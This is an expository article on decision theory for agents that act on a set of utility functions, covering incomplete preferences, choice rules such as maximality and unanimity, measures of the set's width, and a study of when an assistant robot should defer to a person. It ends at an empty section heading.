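# Paralysis and over-permissiveness in agents that act on a set of utility functions

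## Acting on a set of utilities instead of one

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every option open to an agent, with higher numbers for more preferred options. An agent with one utility function can, in principle, calculate these numbers and take the option with the highest. An agent that acts for somebody else often cannot do this, because it has only partly learned that person's values and several functions fit what it knows. One remedy is to act on a *utility set*, the collection of all the utility functions that the agent treats as possible or legitimate statements of the person's values.

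Using a set of utility functions creates a new problem, which depends on the set's *width*, meaning how much its members differ on the options. A wide set rules out few options, so the agent may do almost anything. If it instead waits for the utility functions to agree, it may do almost nothing without asking. A narrow set makes the agent as decisive as an ordinary utility maximiser, so it may be confidently wrong.

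*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this problem in AI assistants, using a game in which a robot serves a person whose utility function only the person knows. After observing some of the person's preferences, the robot can act at once, defer to the person, or do nothing. Deferring passes the decision on or postpones it, while doing nothing is a choice with its own results.

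### Preferences with gaps

A single utility function assigns every option a number, so for any two options, either one ranks higher or they rank equally. Economists call this property completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose axioms underlie the standard theory of expected utility, thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate idealisation. The economist Robert Aumann found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", because a person may lack a ranking of two options without making any mistake (both quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). A person's preferences are *incomplete* if, for some pairs of options, the person neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good.

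There is some experimental evidence for gaps in people's preferences, but its force depends on what counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme cleans the beach completely for $750,000 a year, and the other cleans it partially for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between the programmes directly, 48% picked the full clean-up. A second group of 170 instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases. Cailloux and Destercke count something as a preference only if it stays the same when irrelevant details of the question change, so they infer that many people have no clear preference here. A defender of completeness could reply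 that everyone has a preference and that at least one of the two procedures distorts it. Still, Cailloux and Destercke's requirement seems reasonable if an agent is going to act on the answer.

How should an agent represent a preference with gaps? Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart of the standard theory that does without the assumption. His utility functions work in one direction only. If the person prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), but a higher number does not imply a preference. An agent that maximises such a function will never pick an option when the person prefers another on the menu. It will, however, fill every gap with a ranking that the person never made. (The mathematics also needed a repair: in a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as it stood and gave extra conditions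 under which it holds.)

A set of functions can leave the gaps open. Write U for the utility set. The person finds x at least as good as y exactly when

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

If x scores higher under some members and y under others, the condition fails in both directions, and the result is a gap. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that such a set exists under fairly mild conditions. Their options are lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and u(x) is the lottery's expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They drop completeness but keep the other standard axioms, which are transitivity, independence and a continuity condition. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

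The geometry behind results of this kind, which McCarthy and colleagues set out in general form, is easier to follow than the axioms. The move from y to x can be treated as a direction of change, and the directions that count as improvements form a cone. Each utility function separates the changes that raise it from those that lower it, and the cone contains the changes that lower no function in the set. Adding a function that disagrees with the rest shrinks the cone, so fewer changes count as improvements, but the cone stays the same if the new function is an average of functions already in the set. A utility set can therefore have many members and still be narrow.

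Suppose a person puts one value strictly first and would not give up even the smallest amount of it for any amount of a second value. This ordering violates continuity, and it follows from McCarthy and colleagues' treatment of the continuity axioms that no set of ordinary expected-utility functions can reproduce it. Benavoli and colleagues want an instruction to shut down to have this kind of priority, so they use lexicographic utilities, which compare options on the first value and use the second only to break ties.

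The formula does not specify why the set has more than one member. Cailloux and Destercke distinguish cases where a complete ranking exists but nobody has fully described it from cases where no complete ranking exists. *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray's lecture slides on Amartya Sen's work, similarly distinguishes a person who has not yet compared two options definitively from one who denies that they are comparable. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions that the set may also represent a person's doubts about their own future tastes. The rules for choosing from the set have the same form under all these interpretations, but the reasons for using a particular rule may differ.

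### Rules for choosing from the set

Let X be a finite menu of options. An option x *dominates* y when it is strictly better under every utility in the set:

u(x) > u(y) for every u in U.

*Maximality* is the rule that permits every undominated option:

M(X) = {x in X : no y in X dominates x}.

Options in M(X) are called *maximal*. The *admissible options* under a choice rule are the actions it permits, so under this rule they are the maximal options. A somewhat stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option only if it is best under at least one utility in the set.

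Two options are *incomparable* for the agent when some utilities in the set favour one of them and other utilities favour the other. The *unanimity rule* lets the agent act on x only if

u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in X and every u in U,

and if no option passes, the agent defers. Maximality asks whether anything beats x across the whole set. Unanimity demands that x match or beat everything across the whole set, which is much harder to satisfy.

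The definition of dominance uses a strict inequality, following *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024). That paper holds utility fixed and varies the probabilities of states of the world, but the same algebra applies here because an unknown weight on one of two values behaves just like an unknown probability of one of two states.

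### Five options and three ranges

Suppose each option has a score on two values that the person cares about, and the options are A (10, 0), B (8, 5), C (5, 8), D (0, 10) and E (4, 4). The agent ranks them by

w × first score + (1 − w) × second score,

where w is the weight on the first value. The agent does not know w, only a range in which it lies. Every w in the range gives one utility function, and together they make up the utility set. Written out, the utilities are 10w for A, 5 + 3w for B, 8 − 3w for C, 10 − 10w for D and a constant 4 for E. As w rises from 0 to 1 the best option changes from D to C at 2/7, from C to B at 1/2, and from B to A at 5/7.

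The table gives each option's utility at the lower and then the upper end of three ranges. Because all five utilities are linear in w, an option with higher utility than another at both ends of a range also has higher utility everywhere in between.

| Range of w | A | B | C | D | E | Maximal options | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0 to 10 | 5 to 8 | 8 to 5 | 10 to 0 | 4 | A, B, C, D | defer |
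| [0.4, 0.6] | 4 to 6 | 6.2 to 6.8 | 6.8 to 6.2 | 6 to 4 | 4 | B, C | defer |
| [0.55, 0.65] | 5.5 to 6.5 | 6.65 to 6.95 | 6.35 to 6.05 | 4.5 to 3.5 | 4 | B | take B |

If w can be anywhere in [0, 1], the agent can discard only E. E is always worth 4, and B and C are always worth at least 5, so both dominate it. A does not dominate E, because A is worth less than 4 when w is below 0.4. Each of the other four options is best for some w, so none of them is dominated. But none of the four is at least as good as the others for every w, so the agent defers under the unanimity rule.

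Narrowing the range of w to [0.4, 0.6] removes the two extreme options, A and D, which score at most 6, while B and C always score at least 6.2. B and C remain incomparable because moving from C to B gains three points on the first value and loses three on the second, which is a net loss of 0.6 at w = 0.4 and a net gain of 0.6 at w = 0.6. The agent now has two maximal options instead of four, but under the unanimity rule it must still defer.

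In the range [0.55, 0.65], B always scores highest, with a minimum of 6.65 against maximums of 6.5 for A and 6.35 for C, so both rules now select B. The utility functions in the set still disagree about A and C, since A beats C when w is above about 0.615 and loses to it below that, but this no longer affects the choice because B beats both. All three ranges contain infinitely many utility functions, so counting them would not have predicted these results.

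If the range of w is [0.5, 0.6], B and C tie at w = 0.5 and B is better everywhere else. B does not dominate C, because they tie under one utility function in the set, so C stays maximal. But B is at least as good as every other option under every utility function in the set, so the unanimity rule lets the agent take it. An agent can therefore have more than one maximal option and still have no reason to defer.

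### Incomparable options are not tied

In the middle range, B and C are incomparable rather than tied, so the agent can't treat them as equally good and toss a coin. The small-improvement test shows the difference, because a slight improvement to one option always breaks a tie but can leave incomparable options incomparable. Adding 0.1 to both of B's scores gives B⁺ (8.1, 5.1), which is better than B for every w. If w is known to be exactly 0.5, B and C are tied, and B⁺ beats C by 6.6 to 6.5. If w can be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], B⁺ and C are still incomparable, since C is ahead by 6.8 to 6.3 at w = 0.4 and B⁺ is ahead by 6.9 to 6.2 at w = 0.6. B needs a bonus of more than 0.6 on both scores before it dominates C.

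Gray gives a more human version, in which someone must choose between saving a life, winning a sum of money and winning a larger sum. They may prefer the larger sum to the smaller one but find neither comparable with saving the life. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are then the maximal options, and no option is at least as good as both of the others. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases involve true incomparability, a separate relation of "parity", or vagueness about which option is better.

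An agent that learns from human choices can easily mistake incomparability for a tie. Many systems learn by having a person pick the better of two alternatives. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who must choose between incomparable alternatives may choose at random and reverse the choice later, so their choices may look irrational. The commonly used Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two utilities, so it treats an even split as equal utility. The learner will then rank B⁺ above C because of a bonus that should not have affected the ranking. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, by Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), instead offers the person four answers: first better, second better, indifferent and incomparable. The fourth answer shows where the person's values conflict, but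 it makes the learning problem harder. Drago, Mussi and colleagues prove that no model with sensible behaviour for all four answers keeps the convex loss function that makes the usual fitting problem tractable.

### Where the paralysis comes from

Maximality always permits at least one option when the menu is finite. An option that scores highest under one of the utility functions in the set is maximal, because nothing on the menu is strictly better under that function, so nothing dominates it. An infinite menu may have no maximal option. If the options are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on without end, the next option always dominates. Nakharutai and colleagues note that the rule can return anything from a single option to the entire menu. In their worked example, a substantial restriction on the probabilities of three states eliminates only one of five acts.

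An agent that freezes under a wide utility set must therefore be following some further rule about incomparable options. Take w in [0, 1] again. If the designer lets the agent pick any maximal option, it may pick A, which is worth 10 if only the first value matters and nothing if only the second does. If the designer imposes the unanimity rule, the same agent with the same utility set hands the whole decision back. Cailloux and Destercke also mention a model by Masatlioglu and Ok in which the agent keeps the status quo whenever options are incomparable. How much harm this does depends on the *default*, which is what happens if the agent takes no action.

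Deferring also assumes that someone can answer and that the decision can wait. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses "decisional inescapability" for situations in which an agent may have to choose before it has finished judging. With w in [0, 1] and nobody to ask, the unanimity rule gives the agent no guidance, while maximality still rules out E.

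## How the spread of the set decides how many options survive

In the example with five options, the agent had fewer maximal options each time the range of w narrowed. The number may stay the same when a utility set shrinks, but it can never rise, whatever the menu. To prove this, let U be a utility set and let V be a larger one that contains every function in U and some others. If x dominates y under V, then v(x) > v(y) for every v in V. The functions in U are among these, so x dominates y under U as well. Anything that V rules out, U also rules out. Writing M_U(X) for the options in X that are maximal under U,

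M_U(X) ⊆ M_V(X).

Enlarging the set can thus add maximal options and never removes one. By contrast, if x is at least as good as everything else on the menu under every function in the larger set V, it is also at least as good under every function in the smaller set U. Enlarging the set therefore can't create unanimously best options and may remove some, so an agent that follows the unanimity rule defers at least as often with V as with U.

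### How ties can break the result

The proof relies on the strict inequality in the definition of dominance. Much of the literature on multi-objective optimisation uses a weaker requirement, on which x eliminates y if x is at least as good under every function and strictly better under at least one. *Existence, proper Pareto reducibility, and connectedness in multi-objective optimization* (Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh, 2015) defines both kinds of dominance.

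With the weaker requirement, a larger utility set can permit fewer options, so an agent can lose an option by becoming less certain about the person's values. If the agent knows that w is exactly 0.5, B and C tie and neither eliminates the other. If w can be anywhere in [0.5, 0.6], C stays maximal under strict dominance, but the weaker requirement eliminates it.

If x eliminates y only after the extra functions are added, x and y must have tied under every original function. Pourkarimi and Soleimani-damaneh also note that an option that passes the weaker requirement on some of the objectives is still undominated in the strict sense on all of them, which limits this effect.

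No function in the set ranks C above B, which is a reason to eliminate C. But a designer who does so can no longer assume that more admissible options mean more uncertainty, or vice versa. It seems simpler to keep strict dominance and drop options like C in a separate step afterwards.

### Averages add members but no width

Adding an average of functions already in the set leaves the cone of improvements as it was, and the proof is short. Take utilities u₁, …, uₘ and form a weighted average

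v = λ₁u₁ + … + λₘuₘ,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The difference v(x) − v(y) is the same weighted average of the differences uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y). If x dominates y, all of those differences are positive, and so is their average. Adding v to the set leaves every dominance relation in place, and by monotonicity it can't create a new one. The same argument with "at least as good" covers the unanimity rule.

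This is why we only had to check the ends of a range of w to settle the earlier examples. Every utility in between is a weighted average of the two at the ends.

Löhne and Zillmann (2025), in *Low-Rank Multi-Objective Linear Programming*, prove a version of this for linear objectives and the weaker kind of dominance. Whatever options are available, removing an objective does not change which ones survive if it is a non-negative combination of the objectives that remain. If a list contains two copies of one objective, either copy can therefore be removed, but removing both may change which options survive.

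They also give an example in which adding a single objective has the opposite effect. The options are the points of a cube, with coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1, and the first two objectives are a high x₁ and a low x₂. These don't conflict, and under the weaker kind of dominance only the edge with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 survives. The third objective is a high value of x₂ − x₁, which is minus the sum of the other two. Any change that improves one of the first two without worsening the other makes the third worse, so every point in the cube survives under both the weaker and the strict kind of dominance. If the third objective were the sum itself, the same options would survive as with the first two alone. Both sets of three objectives have two that are linearly independent, so the number of independent objectives predicts width no better than the total number does.

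The result about averages does not extend to E-admissibility, which requires an option to be best under some utility in the set. If the set contains just w = 0 and w = 1, E-admissibility permits only D and A. B and C become admissible only if the set also includes intermediate weights. A designer therefore has to decide whether the averages are themselves plausible statements of the person's values when using E-admissibility, but not when using maximality.

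### Measuring width

Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure a gap in someone's preferences by how large an improvement would close it. To measure incomplete tastes, they take all the sure amounts of money that the person neither strictly prefers nor strictly disprefers to a lottery, and subtract the lowest from the highest. A person with one utility function has only one such amount, so the measure is zero. To measure incomplete beliefs about an event, they take the range of probabilities for which the person cannot rank a bet with that chance of winning against a bet on the event. They also have an overall measure for cases that mix incomplete tastes and beliefs.

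For lotteries with a small spread, the taste measure is approximately

½ × variance × (highest risk aversion − lowest risk aversion),

where risk aversion is −u″/u′ at the lottery's mean, the standard Arrow–Pratt coefficient. Suppose the coefficients in a utility set run from 0.01 to 0.03 per dollar, and the lottery wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The variance is 100, so the person can't rank the lottery against sure amounts within a band about $1 wide. With stakes of $20 the band is roughly $4 wide, although the utility set is the same. Only the extreme coefficients enter the formula, which fits the result about averages.

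The same measure works in the five-option example if we replace the sure amount with an option (s, s), which is worth s whatever the value of w. For an option with scores a and b, the measure is |a − b| × L, where L is the length of the range of w. When w lies in [0.4, 0.6], B is worth between 6.2 and 6.8, so its measure is 0.6. The measure is 2 for A and 0 for E. The width of the set therefore depends on the option at which it is measured.

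Karni and Vierø compare the incompleteness of people's preferences in two ways. Under the stricter comparison, one person's preferences are more incomplete than another's only if they leave open everything that the other's leave open. Many pairs of people can't be ranked this way. The looser comparison considers only the size of the band, so any two people can be ranked at a given lottery or event.

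The demanding comparison has firmer consequences for behaviour, as Karni and Vierø's example of an investor shows. The investor holds equal numbers of two securities, each of which pays a dollar in one of two possible states of the world, and trades only if the new portfolio is better under every probability and every utility in the investor's sets. If the probability of the first state lies anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], the investor keeps the original holding at any relative price between 0.67 and 1.5. For [0.45, 0.55], that range narrows to between 0.82 and 1.22. Karni and Vierø prove that if one investor's beliefs and tastes are both more incomplete on the demanding comparison, that investor has at least as wide a set of portfolios that might be chosen and at least as wide a range of prices at which no trade occurs. Permissiveness and paralysis therefore grow together as incompleteness increases.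 If only the sizes differ, the investor with the larger band is still harder to predict and less ready to trade, but possibly at different prices.

The measures can also miss differences in a set's shape. Karni and Vierø take an example from Amarante and Maccheroni with three states of the world. One set contains the probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and all their averages. The other contains all of these and more, including (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Every event has the same range of probabilities in both sets, so the two sets always get the same score. Suppose an exchange gains 2 in the first state, loses 1 in the second and loses 5 in the third. Its expected value is between 1/3 and 1/2 under every member of the smaller set, but −1/6 at the extra point. An agent with the smaller set should make the exchange, while the larger set doesn't settle whether it should. A designer who records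 a separate range for each uncertain quantity, and ignores how the quantities are linked, could miss this difference, and the measures wouldn't reveal it.

### Options drop out in steps

As a range [l, h] of w shrinks, the measure of width falls smoothly, but the number of surviving options falls in steps. E never survives. A survives while h is at least 5/7 (about 0.714), and below that B dominates it. D survives while l is at most 2/7 (about 0.286), and above that C dominates it. B survives if h is at least 1/2 and l is at most 5/7, and C survives if l is at most 1/2 and h is at least 2/7.

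| Range of w | Length | Surviving options |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | A, B, C, D |
| [0.25, 0.75] | 0.5 | A, B, C, D |
| [0.3, 0.7] | 0.4 | B, C |
| [0.51, 0.7] | 0.19 | B |
| [0.45, 0.55] | 0.1 | B, C |
| [0.55, 0.65] | 0.1 | B |
| [0.49, 0.51] | 0.02 | B, C |

Halving the range from [0, 1] to [0.25, 0.75] doesn't change what the agent may do, though the agent has learned a good deal about the person. Trimming another 0.05 from each end then removes two options. An agent that judges its questions only by the options they eliminate would consider the halving worthless, even though the later trimming depends on it.

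The position of a range matters at least as much as its length. The ranges [0.45, 0.55] and [0.55, 0.65] are equally long, but B and C both survive in the first and only B survives in the second, because the first includes the point where the ranking of B and C reverses. The range [0.51, 0.7] is more than nine times as long as [0.49, 0.51] but has half as many survivors. Monotonicity doesn't apply to either pair because neither range contains the other.

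The thresholds depend on the menu of options as well as on the set of utilities. The utility at w = 0 is not an average of the utilities in [0.25, 0.75], yet adding it changes nothing for these five options. Löhne and Zillmann point out that an objective can be redundant for one collection of options and essential for another. The agent therefore has to check for redundancy again if the menu changes.

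All four survivors in the table are best at some value of w, but a maximal option need not be. Suppose we add a compromise option F (6.4, 6.4), which is worth 6.4 at every w. F is never best, because at least one of B and C is always worth 6.5 or more. But an option dominates F only if it beats F across the whole range. B beats F only when w is above 7/15, and C beats F only when w is below 8/15. F therefore survives in [0.45, 0.55], where neither beats it throughout, but B dominates it in [0.47, 0.53]. F survives in the wider range because of the disagreement between the utilities. Whether that counts against it is debatable, since someone who does not know w might reasonably want an option that is close to the best at every w near the middle of the range.

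### How many options survive in a large menu

We can check five options by hand, but a useful benchmark for a larger menu is the case where k utility functions each rank n options at random, independently and without ties. Let S(n, k) be the expected number of maximal options. One function has a single best option, so S(n, 1) = 1.

For k = 2, list the options from best to worst under one of the functions. An option can only be dominated by something above it in the list, so it survives exactly when the other function ranks it higher than everything above it. The option in place i is the highest of the first i with probability 1/i. Adding these probabilities gives

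S(n, 2) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is the nth harmonic number. *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* has the same result in geometric form, for points scattered at random in a square.

The argument extends to any k. List the options by one of the functions again. The option in place i survives if none of those above it beats it on all of the other k − 1 functions. By symmetry, each of the first i options has the same chance of being undominated among those i, which is S(i, k − 1)/i. So

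S(n, k) = S(1, k − 1)/1 + S(2, k − 1)/2 + … + S(n, k − 1)/n.

Running this recursion gives the following expected numbers.

| Utility functions | 10 options | 100 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 27.9 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 43.9 | 157 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 93.8 | 765 |

An agent with two independent utilities can discard more than 99% of a menu of 1,000 options, but with ten it keeps about three quarters. *On the Probability of a Pareto Record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) gives an equivalent formula and the approximation (ln n)^(k−1)/(k−1)! for very large n. The approximation is poor at ordinary sizes, giving 95 instead of 157 for 1,000 options and five utilities. It still correctly shows that, for a fixed number of utilities, the surviving share of the menu shrinks towards zero as the menu grows. Adding independent utilities while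 the menu stays fixed raises that share towards 100%.

Independence is a strong assumption for functions that are all meant to describe one person, because they fit the same evidence and will usually agree on a lot. Fill and Sun show that the expected number of surviving options can be anything from 1 to n, depending on how the utilities are related. It is 1 if all the functions are copies of each other, and adding copies of a function already in the set never raises it. It is n if each option's utilities, summed across the functions, give the same total, because then no option can be better than another on every function.

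Narrowing the range of w raises the correlation between the utilities at its two ends, so varying the range shows the effect of correlation between these extremes. Suppose 1,000 options each have two independent scores, evenly spread between 0 and 10. For the range [0, 1], the end utilities are the scores themselves, so they are uncorrelated, and the expected number of survivors is 7.5. For [0.25, 0.75], the correlation is 0.6 and the expected number is about 1.9. For [0.4, 0.6], the correlation is 0.92 and the expected number is about 1.3. (The last two counts come from integrating over the positions where a dominating option could lie.) Halving the range made no difference to the five-option menu, but here it cuts the expected number of survivors by about three quarters, because a menu this large almost certainly contains an option close to the top on both scores.

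The overall level of agreement between utilities can still be a misleading guide to how many options survive. In one of Fill and Sun's families of examples, each option has two independent random scores, both divided by the same third random number, and all three numbers have exponential distributions. The two resulting utilities rank two thirds of all pairs of options the same way, compared with half if they were independent, and the expected number of survivors from 1,000 options drops from 7.5 to 2. The drop is so large because a small divisor makes both utilities high together, which concentrates the agreement among the best options.

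Suppose instead that both utilities put the same 500 options in the bottom half and rank them identically, but rank the top 500 in opposite orders. The utilities agree on about three quarters of all pairs, and 500 options survive. Fill and Sun allow for this by defining positive dependence in terms of its effect on the chance that an option is undominated. For the more familiar notion of positive association, they could prove that the expected count falls when there are two options, but not when there are more.

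The second pattern may be more common for real agents, since somebody has often removed the plainly bad options beforehand, leaving options that trade one value against another. Dividing a fixed budget of 10 between two values is an extreme case. If the first value's weight w can be anywhere in [0.49, 0.51], no split dominates any other, so every split survives, however many there are. If w is known to be above 0.5, only the split that gives the most to the first value survives, even if w could be as high as 1.

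## What the set should contain, and the effect of leaving too much out

An agent can be right to permit several options. If the person's values leave w open between 0.4 and 0.6, they don't settle the choice between B and C, so an agent that permits both has understood them correctly. A utility set is too wide or too narrow only relative to the *target set*, the set of utility functions that the person's values really leave open. The target set has one member if those values rank every option (ignoring changes of scale, which don't affect rankings) and several if they leave some options unranked.

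T is the target set and U is the agent's utility set. Adding averages of a set's members doesn't change which options dominate which, so comparing the rankings that T and U imply is more useful than comparing their members. U is too wide where it leaves unranked a pair that T ranks, and too narrow where it ranks a pair that T leaves unranked. The same set can be both too wide and too narrow. For example, if T is the range [0.4, 0.6] and U is [0.55, 0.8], the agent permits A even though B beats A throughout T, and it rules out C even though T permits C.

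By the monotonicity result from the previous section, if U contains T, the agent never rules out an option that T permits, and under the unanimity rule it never acts where it would defer if it used T. But it may permit options that the person's values rule out. If U lies inside T, the agent permits only options that T also permits, but it may drop legitimate options and act when it should have asked. If U and T do not overlap, none of these guarantees hold, and the agent may take an option that the person's values rule out while discarding the best one.

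### Ignorance and unranked options

A utility set may reflect ignorance of the person's values or gaps in the values themselves, and evidence can remove only the ignorance.

Suppose the agent knows that T is a range of length 0.1 somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. To be sure of including T, its set must contain all of [0.3, 0.7], which permits B and C. Further evidence may show that T is [0.55, 0.65], which permits only B. If it shows instead that T is [0.45, 0.55], B and C are both still permitted, and no further question about the person's values will rule out either.

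A single range of w can't show how much of its width comes from conflict in the person's values and how much from the robot's ignorance of those values. Benavoli and colleagues separate the two by giving the robot a probability distribution over *pairs* of utilities. Each pair describes a possible conflict in the person's values, and the distribution describes the robot's uncertainty about which pair is right. As data come in, the distribution can tighten around one pair while the two utilities in that pair stay as different as they were.

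Even someone with a single utility may be unable to tell two options apart when their utilities are close, and may say so. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a threshold σ: the person does not choose one option over the other if their utilities differ by σ or less. They distinguish this from "proper" incomparability, which comes from having several utilities.

Small improvements can help to separate the two cases. B⁺ is B with 0.1 added to both scores. Someone with one utility and a threshold of 0.5 can't tell B⁺ from B, while someone with conflicting values clearly prefers B⁺ to B but may still be unable to rank B⁺ against C. The improvement needed to make one of two unranked options preferred also differs. With one utility, more than 2σ is always enough, but with conflicting values, a larger trade-off needs a larger improvement. When w is open between 0.4 and 0.6, A needs a bonus of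 more than 2 to dominate D, while B needs a bonus of more than 0.6 to dominate C.

### Rival accounts of unranked options

Philosophers' rival accounts of unranked options imply different target sets.

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't exhaust the ways in which two things can compare. One of her examples compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang holds that such a slight difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Yet neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equally creative, since a slightly more creative Michelangelo would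 not clearly be more creative than Mozart. She concludes that they are "on a par". The weak point is the step about slight differences, which resembles the argument that removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap.

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Value Relations* (2008), explains parity in terms of permissible preferences. One option is better than another if every permissible preference ordering ranks it higher, and two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. The permissible orderings closely resemble a utility set with one member for each ordering, except that Rabinowicz lets an ordering leave some pairs of options unranked. He can therefore call two options incomparable, rather than on a par, when every permissible ordering leaves them unranked. A set of ordinary utility functions can't express this difference, because each function ranks every pair of options.

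John Broome argues in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that these cases are vague, just as it can be vague whether someone is bald. Suppose we add a bonus b to both of B's scores. With w open between 0.4 and 0.6, B is worse than C if b is below −0.6, better if b is above 0.6, and unranked in between. It is hard to believe that B starts to be better by the person's values at exactly 0.6, so the upper edge of the unranked zone is presumably vague. But at that vague edge, it is false that C is better and not false that B is better. Broome holds that this asymmetry is enough to make B better, so there can be no zone where neither is better. In his view, it is indeterminate throughout the zone which option is better. Critics reject the step from "not false" to "true". Even if they are right, his point about edges is still a difficulty for any utility set with sharp boundaries.

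A complete ranking might also always exist, and people might hesitate only because they don't know what it is. Donald Regan defended the complete comparability of value in *Value, Comparability, and Choice* (1997). The small-improvement test does not refute him, because someone who doesn't know whether B or C is better will often still not know after a slight improvement to B. It does seem implausible that everyone's values contain an exact exchange rate between, say, family and career that no amount of reflection would reveal, but that is far from a refutation.

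If a complete ranking exists, T has one member, and picking the worse of B and C is a real loss even if nobody can detect it. If parity or permissible orderings are the right account, T has several members and neither pick is a mistake. On Broome's account, it is indeterminate whether either pick is a mistake. The agent can use the same choice rule in every case, but its designer has to decide how long it should keep trying to narrow the set. If the designer wrongly assumes a complete ranking, the agent will keep going until it has assigned the person a weight they never had, whereas wrongly assuming gaps will make it stop too early.

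### How forced choices narrow the set

Forcing people to choose between incomparable options can make them look irrational, and Lemma 4 of Benavoli and colleagues shows what a learner will then infer about someone with two utilities, u₁ and u₂. Write d₁ = u₁(x) − u₁(y) and d₂ = u₂(x) − u₂(y). They assume that the person resolves each forced choice by weighing the utilities, with a weight w drawn afresh each time from a Beta distribution with mean t and a large strength parameter s. A larger s means less variation. The person chooses x when

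w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂ > 0.

For large s, w is roughly normal with standard deviation τ = √(t(1 − t)/s). The left-hand side is then roughly normal too, with mean t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂ and standard deviation τ|d₁ − d₂|. So the probability of choosing x is approximately

Φ( [t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂] / [τ|d₁ − d₂|] ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The numerator is the difference between x and y in one utility, t × u₁ + (1 − t) × u₂. Apart from the varying size of the denominator, this is the standard formula for someone who has a single utility and makes random mistakes. A fully rational person with two utilities therefore looks like an unreliable person with one.

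If t = 0.6 and s = 24, then τ = 0.1. The person chooses B over C when w is above 1/2, which happens about 84% of the time, and A over B when w is above 5/7, which happens about 13% of the time. A learner that assumes one utility will put w at 0.6 and treat the variation around it as error. More data of this kind narrows the agent's set around 0.6 without bringing it any closer to the target, because the weights the person applies still range from roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

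The lemma assumes that the person draws a new weight for each choice. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of resolving forced choices also make a rational person look unreliable. But someone might instead always settle trade-offs as if w were 0.6. Their answers would be consistent and would not show that they regard other weights as equally legitimate. The gap would then be even harder to detect from forced choices than the lemma implies.

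When the weight does vary, the person's apparent mistakes will cluster in choices that involve trade-offs. This is because the denominator is large when u₁ and u₂ disagree about the options and zero when both assign the same difference in utility to them, as they do for B⁺ and B. A model with the same amount of noise for every pair can't represent this pattern, but a designer who looks for it may find it.

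### A simulation with point estimates

Benavoli and colleagues also used their assistance game to study how the robot's own uncertainty affects whether it defers to a person. In that game, the person may choose wrongly, and doing nothing keeps the status quo.

Suppose C is the status quo, the robot recommends B, and the robot is certain that w is 0.6. It values B at 6.8 and C at 6.2. If it expects the person to choose B 84% of the time, it values deferring at 0.84 × 6.8 + 0.16 × 6.2, or about 6.7, which is less than the 6.8 it expects from imposing B. Since the robot is certain, it counts any disagreement as the person's mistake, so by its estimate deferring can only reduce the expected value. Benavoli and colleagues prove this generally for a person with one utility who sometimes errs, and prove a similar result for several utilities.

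Now suppose the robot thinks that w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, and that the person will choose correctly. Imposing B is worth 6.35 on average and keeping C is worth 6.65. Deferring is worth 6.95, because the person will choose C in one case and B in the other.

To test this with real learning methods, Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function and used it to generate 30 noisy preferences. The robot learned from these in four ways:

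- **Point estimate:** the single most probable utility function, comparable to what an ordinary neural network with regularisation would learn.
- **Laplace approximation:** a bell-shaped distribution centred on the point estimate, with a spread set by how sharply the fit worsens nearby.
- **Expectation propagation:** a bell-shaped distribution with its mean and spread matched more carefully to the true posterior.
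- **SkewGP:** the posterior in its actual, lopsided form, which requires sampling.

With the point estimate, the robot never deferred. The other three methods led to broadly similar decisions, and SkewGP's were closest to optimal. For small datasets, each method takes more computation than the one listed before it, so a designer can get most of the benefit from the Laplace approximation, which takes little. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

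The result for the point estimate necessarily follows from the paper's proof. The comparison of the other three methods is more informative, but it measures how often the robot took each action, not how much the person gained when it deferred. More importantly, every simulated person had one utility plus noise, so the experiment shows that representing ignorance makes a robot defer, but it does not test incomparability. If the simulated people had held two utilities and the robot had still assumed one, any of the three better methods would have become more confident in a single weighted sum as the data grew.

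### The cost of false precision

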